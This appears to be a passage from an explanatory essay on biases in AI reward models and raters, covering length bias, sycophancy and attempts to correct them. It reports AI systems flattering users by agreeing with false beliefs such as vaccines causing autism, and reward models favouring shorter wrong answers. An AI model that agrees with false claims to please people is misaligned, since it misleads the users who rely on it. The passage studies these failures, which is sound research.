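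Preferring a wrong solution because it is shorter is plainly a bias, and Fein and colleagues can show this because each problem has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the raters. When both solutions are correct, it is more debatable whether preferring the shorter one is a bias. Many readers would prefer 171 words to 477 that say the same thing, and would not call that a bias. Advice on coping with a bereavement has no correct answer to check it against. Extra length is valuable there if it gives the person something she needed, and only someone who knows what she needed can judge that.

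Agreeing with a user can be a way of respecting her wishes, as when she says she wants a small wedding. It can also be sycophancy as Shapira and colleagues define it, as when she says that vaccines cause autism. Many cases fall in between. The Reddit study used the verdict of other Reddit users as its reference, and they may have been wrong about who was at fault.

Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation worked as a correction for length but not for sycophancy. They suggest that features like sycophancy are entangled with quality and with each other. Ng and colleagues had more success, but they targeted a fixed phrase. Recognising real sycophancy requires comparing the answer with both the user's belief and the facts.

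Checking the facts can show that the belief is false, but not whether the user would rather hear the truth. Someone might consistently want reassurance, however a researcher phrased the question, and act on that preference. It would pass Ghafouri and colleagues' tests for a genuine preference, yet a standard for good assistants could still require a correction. Developers could ask people in advance whether they want an assistant to correct their mistakes. The answers would show which rule people endorse when nothing is at stake, though the wording of this question could influence them too.
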